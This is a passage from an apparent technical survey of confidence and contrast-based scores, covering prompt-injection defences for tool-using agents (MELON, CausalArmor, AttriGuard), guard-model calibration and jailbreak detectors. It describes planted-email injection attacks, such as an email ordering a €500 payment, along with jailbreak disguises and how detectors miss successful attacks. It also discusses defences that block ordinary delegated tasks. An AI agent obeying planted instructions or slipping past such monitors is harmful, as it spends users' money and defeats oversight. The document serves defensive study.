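| Plain probe, tuned in the same way as BICR | 0.093 | 0.766 |
| BICR | 0.071 | 0.786 |
| BICR without the ranking loss | 0.081 | 0.753 |

These are averages over the five models. BICR had the highest AUROC on every model, though on Gemma-3-27B it beat the plain probe by only 0.005. Removing the ranking loss lowered the average AUROC by 0.033, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues present as evidence that the blank images matter. But the plain probe also had no ranking loss, and it trailed BICR by only 0.021. The 0.021 gap is the safer estimate of what the comparison adds, because BICR and the plain probe had the same range of designs and the same tuning budget.

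The ranking loss applies only to correct answers, but it mainly lowered confidence in wrong ones, from an average of 0.49 to 0.42. Average confidence in correct answers fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. The ranking loss also reduced overconfidence at the upper end. Among answers with a confidence of about 0.75, 72% were right with the ranking loss and 64% without it. At the lower end, the probe's scores remained too low, and 23% of the answers it scored below 0.1 were right.

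The effect on calibration was less consistent than on ranking. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the ranking loss raised the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.801 but also raised the ECE from 0.049 to 0.089. AUROC improved most consistently on GQA and on a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. These two sets supplied 71% of the test questions. On the harder medical, financial and college-level questions, BICR improved calibration more than ranking.

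Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained the probe with four other null images, using only Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.801 with a black image, compared with 0.722 for an image with its pixels shuffled, 0.704 for random noise, 0.701 for a heavily blurred original and 0.678 for plain white. They conclude that the null image should contain as little information as possible, but this doesn't explain why white did so much worse than black, since both are uniform.

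The comparison between black and other null images may not have been fair. The runs with black images had an accuracy of 0.728 and an F1 score of 0.787, while those with white images had 0.691 and 0.367. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.) These figures imply that at least 50% of the test answers counted as positive in the black runs and at most 40% in the white ones. The limit is also about 40% for the other three null images. All five sets of runs should have had the same test answers, so the labels or the calculation probably differed. The plain probe also reached 0.772 on this model, which would make all four alternatives to black worse than using no null image. The comparison is weak evidence for choosing black until someone repeats it.

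BICR also requires access to activations, which rules out models available only through a provider's interface. Its test set had only 60 open-ended questions, so the results provide little evidence about long descriptions or conversations. Its developers acknowledge that a model using the image must show different activations for a real and a black image, but that this difference does not prove the model is using the image properly.

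### Sampling answers with and without a document

For text, Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, compare whole sets of answers. Their method, CRUX, samples ten answers with the document and ten without it, groups the answers in each set by meaning, and calculates the entropy H of each set. The first of its two measures is

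ΔH = H(without the document) − H(with the document)

A high ΔH means the document narrowed the range of answers the model gave. A value near zero is ambiguous, because the model may have been able to answer without the document or may have failed to interpret it. The second measure, unified consistency, is how similar all twenty answers are to one another, which separates these two cases. A small neural network then combines the two measures into a confidence score.

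The table shows the extreme cases, with invented samples.

| Situation | Without the document | With the document | ΔH | Similarity of all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document supplies the answer | Ten different answers | Ten identical answers | 2.30 | Medium |
| The model already knows the answer | Ten identical answers | The same ten answers | 0 | High |
| The model cannot use the document | Ten different answers | Ten more different answers | 0 | Low |
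| The document supplies a false answer | Ten different answers | Ten identical answers | 2.30 | Medium |

The first and last rows are identical, so CRUX would assign the same confidence with a misleading document as with a reliable one. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, because they kept only questions that could be answered from the document.

On those questions, CRUX had a higher AUROC than six other scores in all ten combinations of two models and five datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.892 to 0.957 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.753 to 0.906 for Qwen-14B. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from almost zero to 0.117. Some of that lead may come from the neural network, which learns to weight the two measures, while the alternatives are fixed formulas.

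Comparing answers with and without the document contributes less than the overall results suggest. When Yuan and colleagues removed unified consistency and relied on ΔH, Llama's AUROC did not exceed the best alternative's on any of the five datasets. On EduQG, a set of educational questions, it dropped from 0.957 to 0.763. They explain that models can answer many of these questions from general knowledge, so removing the document changes little. The same limitation appeared in the ripe banana example, where the model was right and the evidence gain was close to zero.

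Both comparisons could be useful in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. The model's confidence without a document can help the system decide whether to search, and comparing the model's answers with and without the document shows whether the document had an effect. Neither shows whether the document is true or comes from a good source. Yuan and colleagues propose that future work evaluate confidence in the answers together with confidence in the retrieved documents, including their relevance and the reliability of their sources.

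### Whether the gain favours the right answer

An answer's gain in probability from the evidence is more informative when compared with the gains of other possible answers. If a picture contains a backpack and no person, adding the picture should raise the probability of "backpack" by a larger factor than that of "person". Contrastive decoding with a changed image as its reference depends on this assumption, because it shifts the model's choice towards the answer that gained more.

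Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, test the assumption directly. They argue that the usual tests of contrastive decoding cannot do so because three side effects can also change the results:

- Most methods exclude tokens that the original model finds improbable. This filter reduced invented objects for all four methods in their experiments, although the comparison itself had not changed.
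- Contrastive decoding changes the style of a description, and the new wording affects what the model writes next. After a more descriptive opening that mentioned no additional objects, the share of continuations with an invented object rose from 20.0% to 31.7%.
- A method can gain accuracy on yes-or-no questions simply by saying yes more often. Contrasting with a noisy image raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4% to 76.6%, but it also raised false claims about absent objects from 8.1% to 10.4%.

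CONCOR avoids these effects by using multiple-choice questions and reading the model's raw scores, or logits, for the options before any filtering. The main test has 2,000 photographs, each with one object that is present and four that are absent. Some of the absent objects often appear in similar scenes, which makes them tempting guesses. For each option, the benchmark subtracts the logit in the reference case from the logit in the original case. It then calculates

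margin = difference for the present object − average difference for the absent objects

Converting logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every option's logit, and this constant cancels in the margin. The margin is therefore the evidence gain of the right answer minus the average gain of the wrong ones, measured against whatever reference the method uses. A positive margin means the right answer gained more than the wrong ones did on average.

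The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Without contrastive decoding, the model chose the right object on 71.1% of the questions. The last column uses three times the normal contrast strength.

| Reference | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy | Accuracy, triple strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with added noise (VCD) | −0.029 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction to act confused (ICD) | 0.393 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
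| Only image parts with low attention (SID) | 1.279 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Only image parts with unusually high attention (AvisC) | 3.254 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The noisy image provided no useful signal on average, and on most questions it favoured the absent objects. Asadi and colleagues also found that distorted images make a poor reference, using different models, tasks and a different type of distortion. The two methods that manipulate the model's internal representation of the image had much larger average margins.

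The consistency of the margin's sign mattered as well as its average size. SID had a larger average margin than ICD, but its margin was negative on about a quarter of the questions. SID corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 right ones wrong, while ICD corrected 135 and made 8 wrong. Tripling the strength amplified both harmful and helpful changes, so it improved ICD and made SID worse.

The same reference can behave differently in another model. The confused instruction had a positive margin on only 5.6% of questions on InstructBLIP-13B, compared with 93.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. AvisC was more reliable, with a positive margin on at least 92% of the single-answer questions for all four models. All four models date from 2023, and Chen and colleagues did not test any of the references as a way to score confidence.

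A large margin on single objects did not guarantee better descriptions. In a separate test of longer texts, AvisC raised the share of responses with a hallucination from 46.4% to 48.0%, while SID lowered it to 39.0%. Earlier wording seems to be part of the reason. When the original model continued an opening written by AvisC instead of one of its own, its hallucination rate rose from 21.3% to 23.3%.

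## Comparing an agent's actions with and without the user's request

Evidence gain is measured by removing the document and keeping the question, but with an AI agent it can be more useful to remove the user's request and keep the documents. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by reading a mailbox or sending money. It writes a tool call, which names the tool and fills in the details, and other software executes the call.

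Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The agent may follow these instructions even though the user didn't give them and may never see them. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) attributes the problem to language models receiving trusted instructions and untrusted content in the same context, with no reliable separation between them. The attack differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the one trying to misuse the model.

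### The masked run

If an email has taken control of an agent, the agent's next action should depend on the email and hardly at all on what the user asked for. With a for the action, u for the user's request and r for the retrieved text,

hijacked agent: p(a | u, r) ≈ p(a | r)

normal agent: p(a | u, r) ≫ p(a | r)

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turn this into a test that needs no access to the probabilities. They run the agent a second time with the user's request masked and check whether it proposes the same action. Most contrastive scores look for a large difference, but here the warning sign is that there is none. At each step, MELON does the following:

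1. Gather everything the tools have returned so far into one text, leaving out the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.
2. Give the agent this text with a neutral request, which tells it to summarise the contents and to follow any instructions in them first.
3. Add any tool calls that the agent proposes to a list, without executing them. The list also keeps the calls from earlier masked runs.
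4. Let the agent propose its next tool calls in the normal run.
5. Compare each of these with every call on the list. If any pair is similar enough, stop the agent. Otherwise, execute the calls and continue.

For the comparison, MELON writes each call as a short text and drops details that can vary without changing its purpose. Only the recipients of an email count, and only the recipient and amount of a payment. An embedding model then converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two calls is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

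similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| × |v₂|)

The threshold is 0.8, though any value from 0.5 to 0.9 gave almost the same results.

The method needs the neutral request because a model that sees tool results without any request tends to invent plausible calls. It also needs the list because the masked run has no user task to finish first, so it may reach a planted instruction several steps before the normal run does. In tests with GPT-4o and the most effective of four attacks, 0.95% of injections succeeded against the complete method. The rate rose to 1.75% without the list and to 2.70% when the experimenters deleted the user's request instead of replacing it. It rose to 17.33% when they compared the agent's whole responses instead of only its tool calls, since two runs can describe the same action in different words.

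Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails asks for a payment of €500 to a certain account. After the agent has read the inbox, there are three main possibilities:

| Situation | Normal run | Masked run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email contains instructions | Writes the summary | Writes a summary | The agent continues |
| An email requests a payment and the agent ignores it | Writes the summary | Proposes the payment | No match, so the agent continues |
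| An email requests a payment and the agent obeys it | Proposes the payment | Proposes the payment | Match, so MELON stops the agent before it pays |

If MELON raised an alarm whenever the masked run proposed a tool call, it would interrupt agents that were ignoring the planted instruction and doing the user's task, as in the second row.

### When the user delegates the decision

Now suppose the user says, "Do whatever the email from my landlord says," and in the email the landlord asks for €500. The agent proposes the payment in the normal run, as the user wanted. It also proposes the payment in the masked run, because the neutral request is also to follow instructions in the text, which means nearly the same thing as the user's request. MELON therefore stops a legitimate payment although there is no attacker.

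With GPT-4o, MELON raised nine false alarms on 97 ordinary tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that in all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. One user wanted it to complete a to-do list on a website, and another wanted it to pay a bill stored in a file. They argue that these alarms are justified because nobody had verified the instructions. That is reasonable for the to-do list, but paying a bill is an ordinary errand, and most users would consider the refusal a mistake. The paired runs cannot settle this because they contain no information about whether the bill is genuine.

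Users also differ in how much they leave for the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, groups tasks by this difference. In its banking tasks, injections against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open, 23.2% in an intermediate group and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The masked run is therefore least informative on the kind of task where injections succeed most often.

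### Protection and lost work

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office agents. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each of which pairs a user task with a malicious one. An injection succeeds only if the agent completes every step of the malicious task. The results for agents under attack are averages over four wordings of the injection. The last version for each model also repeats the user's request after every tool result, to keep the agent's attention on it.

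| Model | Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.06% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.24% |
| GPT-4o | MELON with repeated request | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.32% |
| o3-mini | None | 57.7% | 46.5% | 15.78% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 50.5% | 36.3% | 0.95% |
| o3-mini | MELON with repeated request | 55.7% | 37.3% | 0.56% |
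| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 74.9% | 54.7% | 28.50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON | 63.9% | 46.3% | 1.27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON with repeated request | 67.0% | 52.9% | 0.72% |

MELON blocks nearly all of these injections, but it also makes the agent complete fewer tasks when there is no attack. With GPT-4o, the number fell from 78 to 66 out of 97. The nine false alarms can explain at most nine of the twelve lost tasks, so something else, perhaps variation between runs, must explain the rest.

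The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to an extended version that averages the similarity over n different neutral requests. If the average similarity in harmless cases is μ and the threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and a hundred masked runs at every step, this limit is about 0.0003. But the bound requires the runs to make independent errors, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same text each time. The matching bound for missed attacks assumes that an attack's average similarity is above the threshold, which is much of what one would need to prove about a defence.

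Developers of two rival methods have since retested MELON. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own defence on newer models. The table shows their results for AgentDojo's standard attack, with running time relative to an undefended agent.

| Model | Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Successful injections | Running time, no attack |
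|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 49.5% | 13.8% | 0.5% | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 50.9% | 0.6% | 1.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 89.4% | 84.0% | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | MELON | 74.3% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 2.31 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 83.7% | 0.0% | 1.27 |

MELON performed poorly with Claude. Only 2.3% of injections succeeded without a defence, yet MELON halved the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack. In most of the runs that MELON disrupted, the malicious task would have failed anyway, and comparing the two runs was supposed to prevent such needless disruption. A masked run has less benefit when the model already resists most injections, but it can disrupt just as much of the agent's work.

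### Measuring the influence of each part

CausalArmor replaces the second run with a calculation. For a proposed action Y, a context C and any part X of that context, the influence of X is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

CausalArmor applies the evidence gain formula to an agent's action. It computes this measure of influence for the user's request and for each tool result, dividing by the number of tokens in the action. It flags a tool result whose influence exceeds that of the request or comes within a chosen margin of it (zero by default).

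In an invented example, an agent proposes to send €500 to an account number it found in an email. In one case the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, and in the other the user asked the agent to pay the invoice.

| | User asked for a summary | User asked to pay the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the payment, full context | −1 | −1 |
| Without the user's request | −1.5 | −9 |
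| Without the email | −25 | −25 |
| Influence of the request | 0.5 | 8 |
| Influence of the email | 24 | 24 |

The request matters far more in the second case, but the email still has more influence because the model could hardly guess the account number without it. CausalArmor would flag both payments. Kim and colleagues found that the user's request usually has the most influence in harmless AgentDojo runs, so payments like the second one may be exceptions.

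When CausalArmor flags an action, another model, which sees the user's request and the tool involved, rewrites the suspicious text to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. CausalArmor also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text, since the agent may already have accepted the planted instruction. The agent then proposes its action again. Letting the agent continue in this way probably explains much of why CausalArmor completes more tasks than MELON, but a legitimate payment that is flagged then depends on how well the rewriting model separates facts from instructions.

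The same calculation can help people investigate an agent's action afterwards. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses it as a baseline for finding which earlier parts of a long record led to an action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues that such scores do not show which aspect of the action they explain. In the invoice example, the request explains why the agent paid and the email explains which account it paid, but a single score for the whole call mixes the two.

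### Weakening the retrieved text

The opposite test keeps the user's request and weakens the retrieved text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite tool results so that they keep their facts but no longer read as commands. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." The agent then chooses its next action again, with the same request and past actions but the rewritten results. If the agent proposes the same call again, AttriGuard allows it. Otherwise, it blocks the call, warns the agent and lets it continue with the user's task.

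In the inbox example, the agent should no longer make the payment once the email is rewritten as a report that someone wants €500. If the user had asked the agent to pay the bill, it should still pay, because the request gives it a reason to and the rewritten bill still contains the account number. This test can therefore avoid MELON's false alarm over the bill.

AttriGuard's test also fails under complete delegation. If the user asks the agent to do everything in a file, a harmful item in that file may survive the rewriting because the user authorised whatever the file contained. AttriGuard would tend to allow the resulting action, while MELON would tend to block it. He and colleagues exclude these cases from AttriGuard's scope, along with attacks that achieve their goal through the agent's text alone. Together, these exclusions removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from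 AgentDojo.

On the remaining 882 cases, AttriGuard stopped every injection in four standard forms, with four models. When there was no attack, the number of completed tasks rose from 53 to 62 out of 92 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 55 to 50 on Llama 3.3 70B. In the same tests, MELON reduced successful injections from 16.9% to 0.3% on Gemini but only from 15.5% to 10.5% on Llama, much worse than the 1.27% its developers reported for that Llama model. The two groups used different attack wordings and somewhat different test cases, so the reason for the gap is unclear. He et al. also found that determined attackers could remove most of MELON's protection and a much smaller part of AttriGuard's.

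Both methods compare only the agent's tool calls, not what it writes to its user, so they don't detect a planted instruction that changes only the summary of the inbox.

### Cost, randomness and irreversible actions

MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls and the price. The two runs can happen in parallel, which should limit the delay, but Kim and colleagues still measured more than twice the normal running time. AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended agent in tests under attack, partly because it also rewrites the tool results. CausalArmor is faster because it checks only actions such as sending, writing and executing, and because a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, computes the influences in one batch. But CausalArmor's scores describe what influences Gemma, which may differ from what influences the agent.

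Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Both MELON and AttriGuard used the setting that minimises randomness, but He and colleagues still saw occasional differences between runs, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different machines or model versions. In MELON, a chance difference can hide a match and let an attack through, while in AttriGuard it can make a legitimate call fail to reappear. AttriGuard therefore uses another model to judge calls that use the same tool with different details. When there was no attack, requiring identical details instead lowered the share of tasks that GPT-4.1-mini completed from 70.6% to 64.7%. Chance differences are more likely to arise in long tasks. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, AttriGuard reduced the share that Llama completed by roughly 20 percentage points.

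*AgentSentry* (2026) repeats both the normal and the masked run several times from a saved state, which should reduce the effect of a single odd run but requires more computation. The repeated runs have no side effects, which is essential when the action under test is a payment or a deletion. MELON and AttriGuard also avoid side effects during testing because they check a call before executing it and never execute the calls from the second run. They still cannot undo a harmful call that passed the check at an earlier step. For long tasks, He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. This would also suit the landlord's €500 example, since the user can check whether the email is genuine.

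## Comparing safe and unsafe verdicts

Tests for hijacked agents usually need a second run of the model. Comparing the verdicts of a guard model, which labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, needs only one run, because that run gives a probability for each label. The relative size of the two probabilities is more informative than the label alone. A company can use it, for instance, to set a stricter threshold for a children's app.

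### Turning a verdict into a score

Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe a family of guard models from IBM. The guard receives the text and a definition of the risk, with an instruction to answer "Yes" if the risk is present and "No" if it isn't. The obvious score compares the probabilities of those two tokens. But a model's vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with different capitals or a leading space, and these compete for probability just as "Whirlpool bath" competed with "Bathtub". Granite Guardian therefore takes the 20 most probable first tokens and adds up the variants:

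U = Σ p(t), over tokens that contain "yes"

S = Σ p(t), over tokens that contain "no"

probability of risk = U / (U + S)

Suppose the guard gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 |
| "yes" | 0.15 |
| "YES" | 0.05 |
| "No" | 0.35 |
| "no" | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.10 |

Comparing only "Yes" and "No" gives a probability of risk of 0.30/0.65 = 0.46, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Including the variants makes U 0.50 and S 0.40, which raises the probability to 0.56. Granite Guardian takes its label from the first token it generates, which would be "No" here, so the label and the score can disagree in close cases.

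The same score in logarithms is log U − log S, or 0.22 in this example. This is a contrastive score with λ = 1, but it compares two labels for one text, whereas evidence gain compares one answer in two contexts.

Dividing by U + S hides how much probability went to neither label. If U were 0.05 and S 0.04, the result would be 0.56, although 91% of the guard's probability would be on something other than a verdict. The matching rule is also loose, since "not" and "know" both contain "no".

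On a combined set of public benchmarks, the larger Granite Guardian model had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.826 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 0.772 for the largest of Google's ShieldGemma models. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, the Granite Guardian model caught 68% of the harmful texts. The choice of threshold also matters. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the ShieldGemma model had an AUROC of 0.880 but an F1 score of only 0.177, because it ranked the prompts fairly well but labelled most of the harmful ones safe. Padhi and colleagues tested it with only its policy on dangerous content, which probably lowered its scores for other kinds of harm.

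### Calibration and the blank input

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 for prompts, from WildGuard, and 0.114 for responses, from MD-Judge. Several guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

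Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on those from Solar. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.928 and an ECE of 0.349. Overconfidence alone cannot push ECE above the error rate, which this F1 score limits to about 13%, so either WildGuard was too unsure of many correct verdicts or the two figures come from different calculations.

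Contextual calibration tries to correct a guard's bias towards one label. It scores an input without content, such as a single space, and divides each label's probability by the result:

corrected score for a label ∝ p(label | text) / p(label | blank)

This correction resembles the one by Holtzman and colleagues, who divided an answer's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase. Llama Guard 3 rated a blank prompt 90.5% safe and 9.5% unsafe. If it rates another prompt 70% safe and 30% unsafe, the corrected values are 0.70/0.905 = 0.77 for safe and 0.30/0.095 = 3.16 for unsafe. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give a corrected rating of 80% unsafe.

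With two labels, this correction shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount, so it cannot change how the texts rank. It has the same effect on verdicts as lowering the threshold for "unsafe" from 50% to 9.5%. It also assumes that a blank prompt should be rated equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is strange because a blank prompt is harmless.

Liu and colleagues report that the correction improved calibration on prompts for every guard except WildGuard. But two of their seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that shifts towards "unsafe" will usually look better calibrated on them. The last two columns of the table exclude these two sets.

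| Guard model | Blank prompt rated safe | ECE, all seven sets | ECE, corrected | ECE, five mixed sets | ECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 0.285 | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.199 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 29.4% | 0.227 | 0.217 | 0.197 | 0.152 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 53.1% | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.157 |
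| WildGuard | 99.5% | 0.144 | 0.241 | 0.181 | 0.337 |

On the mixed sets, only two of the six guards improved. WildGuard had the worst result because the correction lowered its threshold to 0.5%. This happened because WildGuard gave a blank prompt a very high probability of being safe. On responses, the correction made calibration worse for seven of nine guards.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant to soften or sharpen its probabilities. It improved calibration on responses for eight of the nine, but unlike the blank input, it requires some labelled examples.

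### The first token of the reply

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced Free Jailbreak Detection, which uses probabilities that the answering model already computes instead of running a separate guard model. Chen and colleagues observed that several models were less confident in the first token of their reply after a jailbreak than after an ordinary prompt. They think confidence drops either because the instructions conflict with the model's safety training or because that training did not cover that type of prompt.

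The score is the probability of the most likely first token, and the system flags the prompt if the score is too low. Chen and colleagues make two adjustments. They put a short sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, which tends to raise confidence more for ordinary prompts than for jailbreaks. They also apply temperature scaling, which can change how prompts rank by score when there are more than two options. In their example, raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 give the top token a probability of 0.73, while scores of 10, 8 and 8 give it 0.79. At twice the temperature, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses.

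The tests covered six models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco families and four groups of attacks. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.747 to 0.991 and was higher than that of three other detectors in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and attack group. The running time was 396 seconds with detection and 394 without it.

The added sentence is essential for some models. Without it, the AUROC for one group of attacks was 0.171 on the smaller Vicuna model and 0.047 on the larger one, so the models were usually more confident after an attack. Adding it to the prompt raised the AUROCs to 0.796 and 0.937. Confusion can't be the whole explanation if these attacks made the models more confident when the sentence was missing.

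The method also assumes that a harmless prompt has one obvious opening for its reply, which isn't true of a request for a poem. The harmless prompts in the tests came from ordinary collections of conversations, reasoning problems and language tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how the method handles harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. An attacker who knew the model and the detector reduced the AUROC to 0.476, about the level of guessing. The models tested are also old, and a newer model that starts every reply with the same stock phrase would make the first token uninformative.

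### The refusal direction

Another signal comes from the answering model's activations. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, use the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had identified in 2024. To find it, they run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

d = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

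r = d / |d|

score of a new prompt = h · r

Here h is the new prompt's activation vector, and the dot product measures how far h extends along direction r. The experimenters calculate a candidate direction at several token positions in each layer, then choose the one that works best on a separate set of prompts.

Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the harmful mean is (4, 3) and the harmless mean is (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean scores 4.8 and the harmless mean −0.2. A new prompt with activations (2, 2) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.

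Chen, Wang and colleagues set the threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of harmless prompts, which should let about 97.5% of them through if their scores follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation in the example is 1, the threshold is 1.8 and the system flags the new prompt.

As with BICR, the experimenters make the comparison when they build the detector, and each new prompt needs only one run. Some probes for deception use a similar contrast between honest and deceptive text. The score measures how closely a prompt resembles the harmful prompts used to find the direction, so a disguised request may score low. To reduce this problem, Chen, Wang and colleagues look for parts of the prompt and the response that match in meaning, and score those instead of the whole prompt.

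### Successful jailbreaks with low scores

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found that several internal scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the highest-scoring jailbreaks were not the most dangerous.

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and prepared two versions of each, one plain and one disguised as a jailbreak. Disguising the harmless requests too prevents a detector from succeeding merely by recognising the disguise. They inserted a short learned probe near the start of each prompt and measured how much attention it received. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. A classifier trained on these measurements produced the main score, which rated harmful intent. The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer the prompts without the probe and used Llama Guard 3 to judge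 whether the replies were harmful.

The disguise raised the number of harmful replies to the 100 harmful requests from 5 to 27. It also lowered the score's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still fairly good. But the score's AUROC for ranking the 27 successful jailbreaks against the 73 failures was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343). When the experimenters retrained the probe from five different starting points, the AUROC with the disguise ranged from 0.770 to 0.861 for harmful against harmless requests, and from 0.130 to 0.246 for successful against failed jailbreaks.

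Both results can hold because they compare different groups. Suppose three harmless prompts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two successful jailbreaks score 0.4 and 0.5, and three failed ones score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC for harmful intent is 1. Among the harmful prompts, the successful jailbreaks all score below the failed ones, so the AUROC for success is 0. A threshold of 0.6 would block all three failed jailbreaks but neither successful one.

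A likely reason is that models tend to refuse the requests they most clearly represent as harmful. A jailbreak that obscures the harm would then both lower the score and make refusal less likely. Luo and colleagues propose a related explanation, that obscuring the harm weakens the features the score depends on and separately changes what makes the model comply. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiments don't identify the cause.

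The next table compares several scores. The first two columns of figures show results for the disguised requests, and the last shows results for 350 existing jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, 133 of which succeeded.

| Score | AUROC, harmful or harmless | AUROC, successful or failed | AUROC, successful or failed, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the learned probe | 0.803 | 0.220 | 0.359 |
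| Attention to inserted rare words | 0.760 | 0.195 | 0.374 |
| Attention with nothing inserted | 0.751 | 0.149 | 0.449 |
| Refusal words compared with agreement words | 0.782 | 0.248 | – |
| Llama Guard | 0.840 | 0.507 | 0.625 |

The reversal is much weaker on the existing prompts, where the score based on attention with nothing inserted is close to chance. Llama Guard doesn't show the reversal, but it was no better than chance at predicting success on the disguised requests. Its 0.625 on WildJailbreak may be somewhat inflated, since Llama Guard 3 also provided the main labels for success. The refusal direction comes from the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts as these internal scores, so it could have the same problem, but the table doesn't include results for it.

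A filter based on the learned probe still does some good. Luo and colleagues set a threshold that blocked 5.7% of harmless prompts. The filter then stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones, which reduced the number of harmful replies from 27 to 23. It stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have with the same number of false alarms. But the harmful prompts that passed the filter were more likely to succeed, with 35% producing a harmful reply compared with 27% before filtering.

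The activations do contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same internal measurements, with outcomes as the labels instead of harmful intent, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on held-out requests. On WildJailbreak it reached 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The training label therefore explains much of the failure. However, such a classifier predicts what one model will do, and a classifier for a different model would need to be trained on that model's outcomes.

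The reversal varied in strength across models. When each model supplied its own score, the AUROC for success was 0.078 on Qwen and 0.470 on Mistral. Mistral complied with 68 of the 100 harmful requests even without a disguise, so a jailbreak had little refusal to overcome. Across seven other kinds of attack on Llama, the combined AUROC was 0.313.

The main result depends on only 27 successes, and no human checked the labels. A second AI judge counted only 14 successes, all among the same 27, but the AUROC was again 0.220. The direction of the effect on Llama therefore seems fairly secure, but its size is less certain.

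### Request, compliance and response

Predicting harm requires answers to three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the model will comply, and whether the response is harmful. The answers often differ, as in these invented cases.

| Exchange | Harmful request? | Does the model comply? | Harmful response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a hateful joke and the model declines | Yes | No | No |
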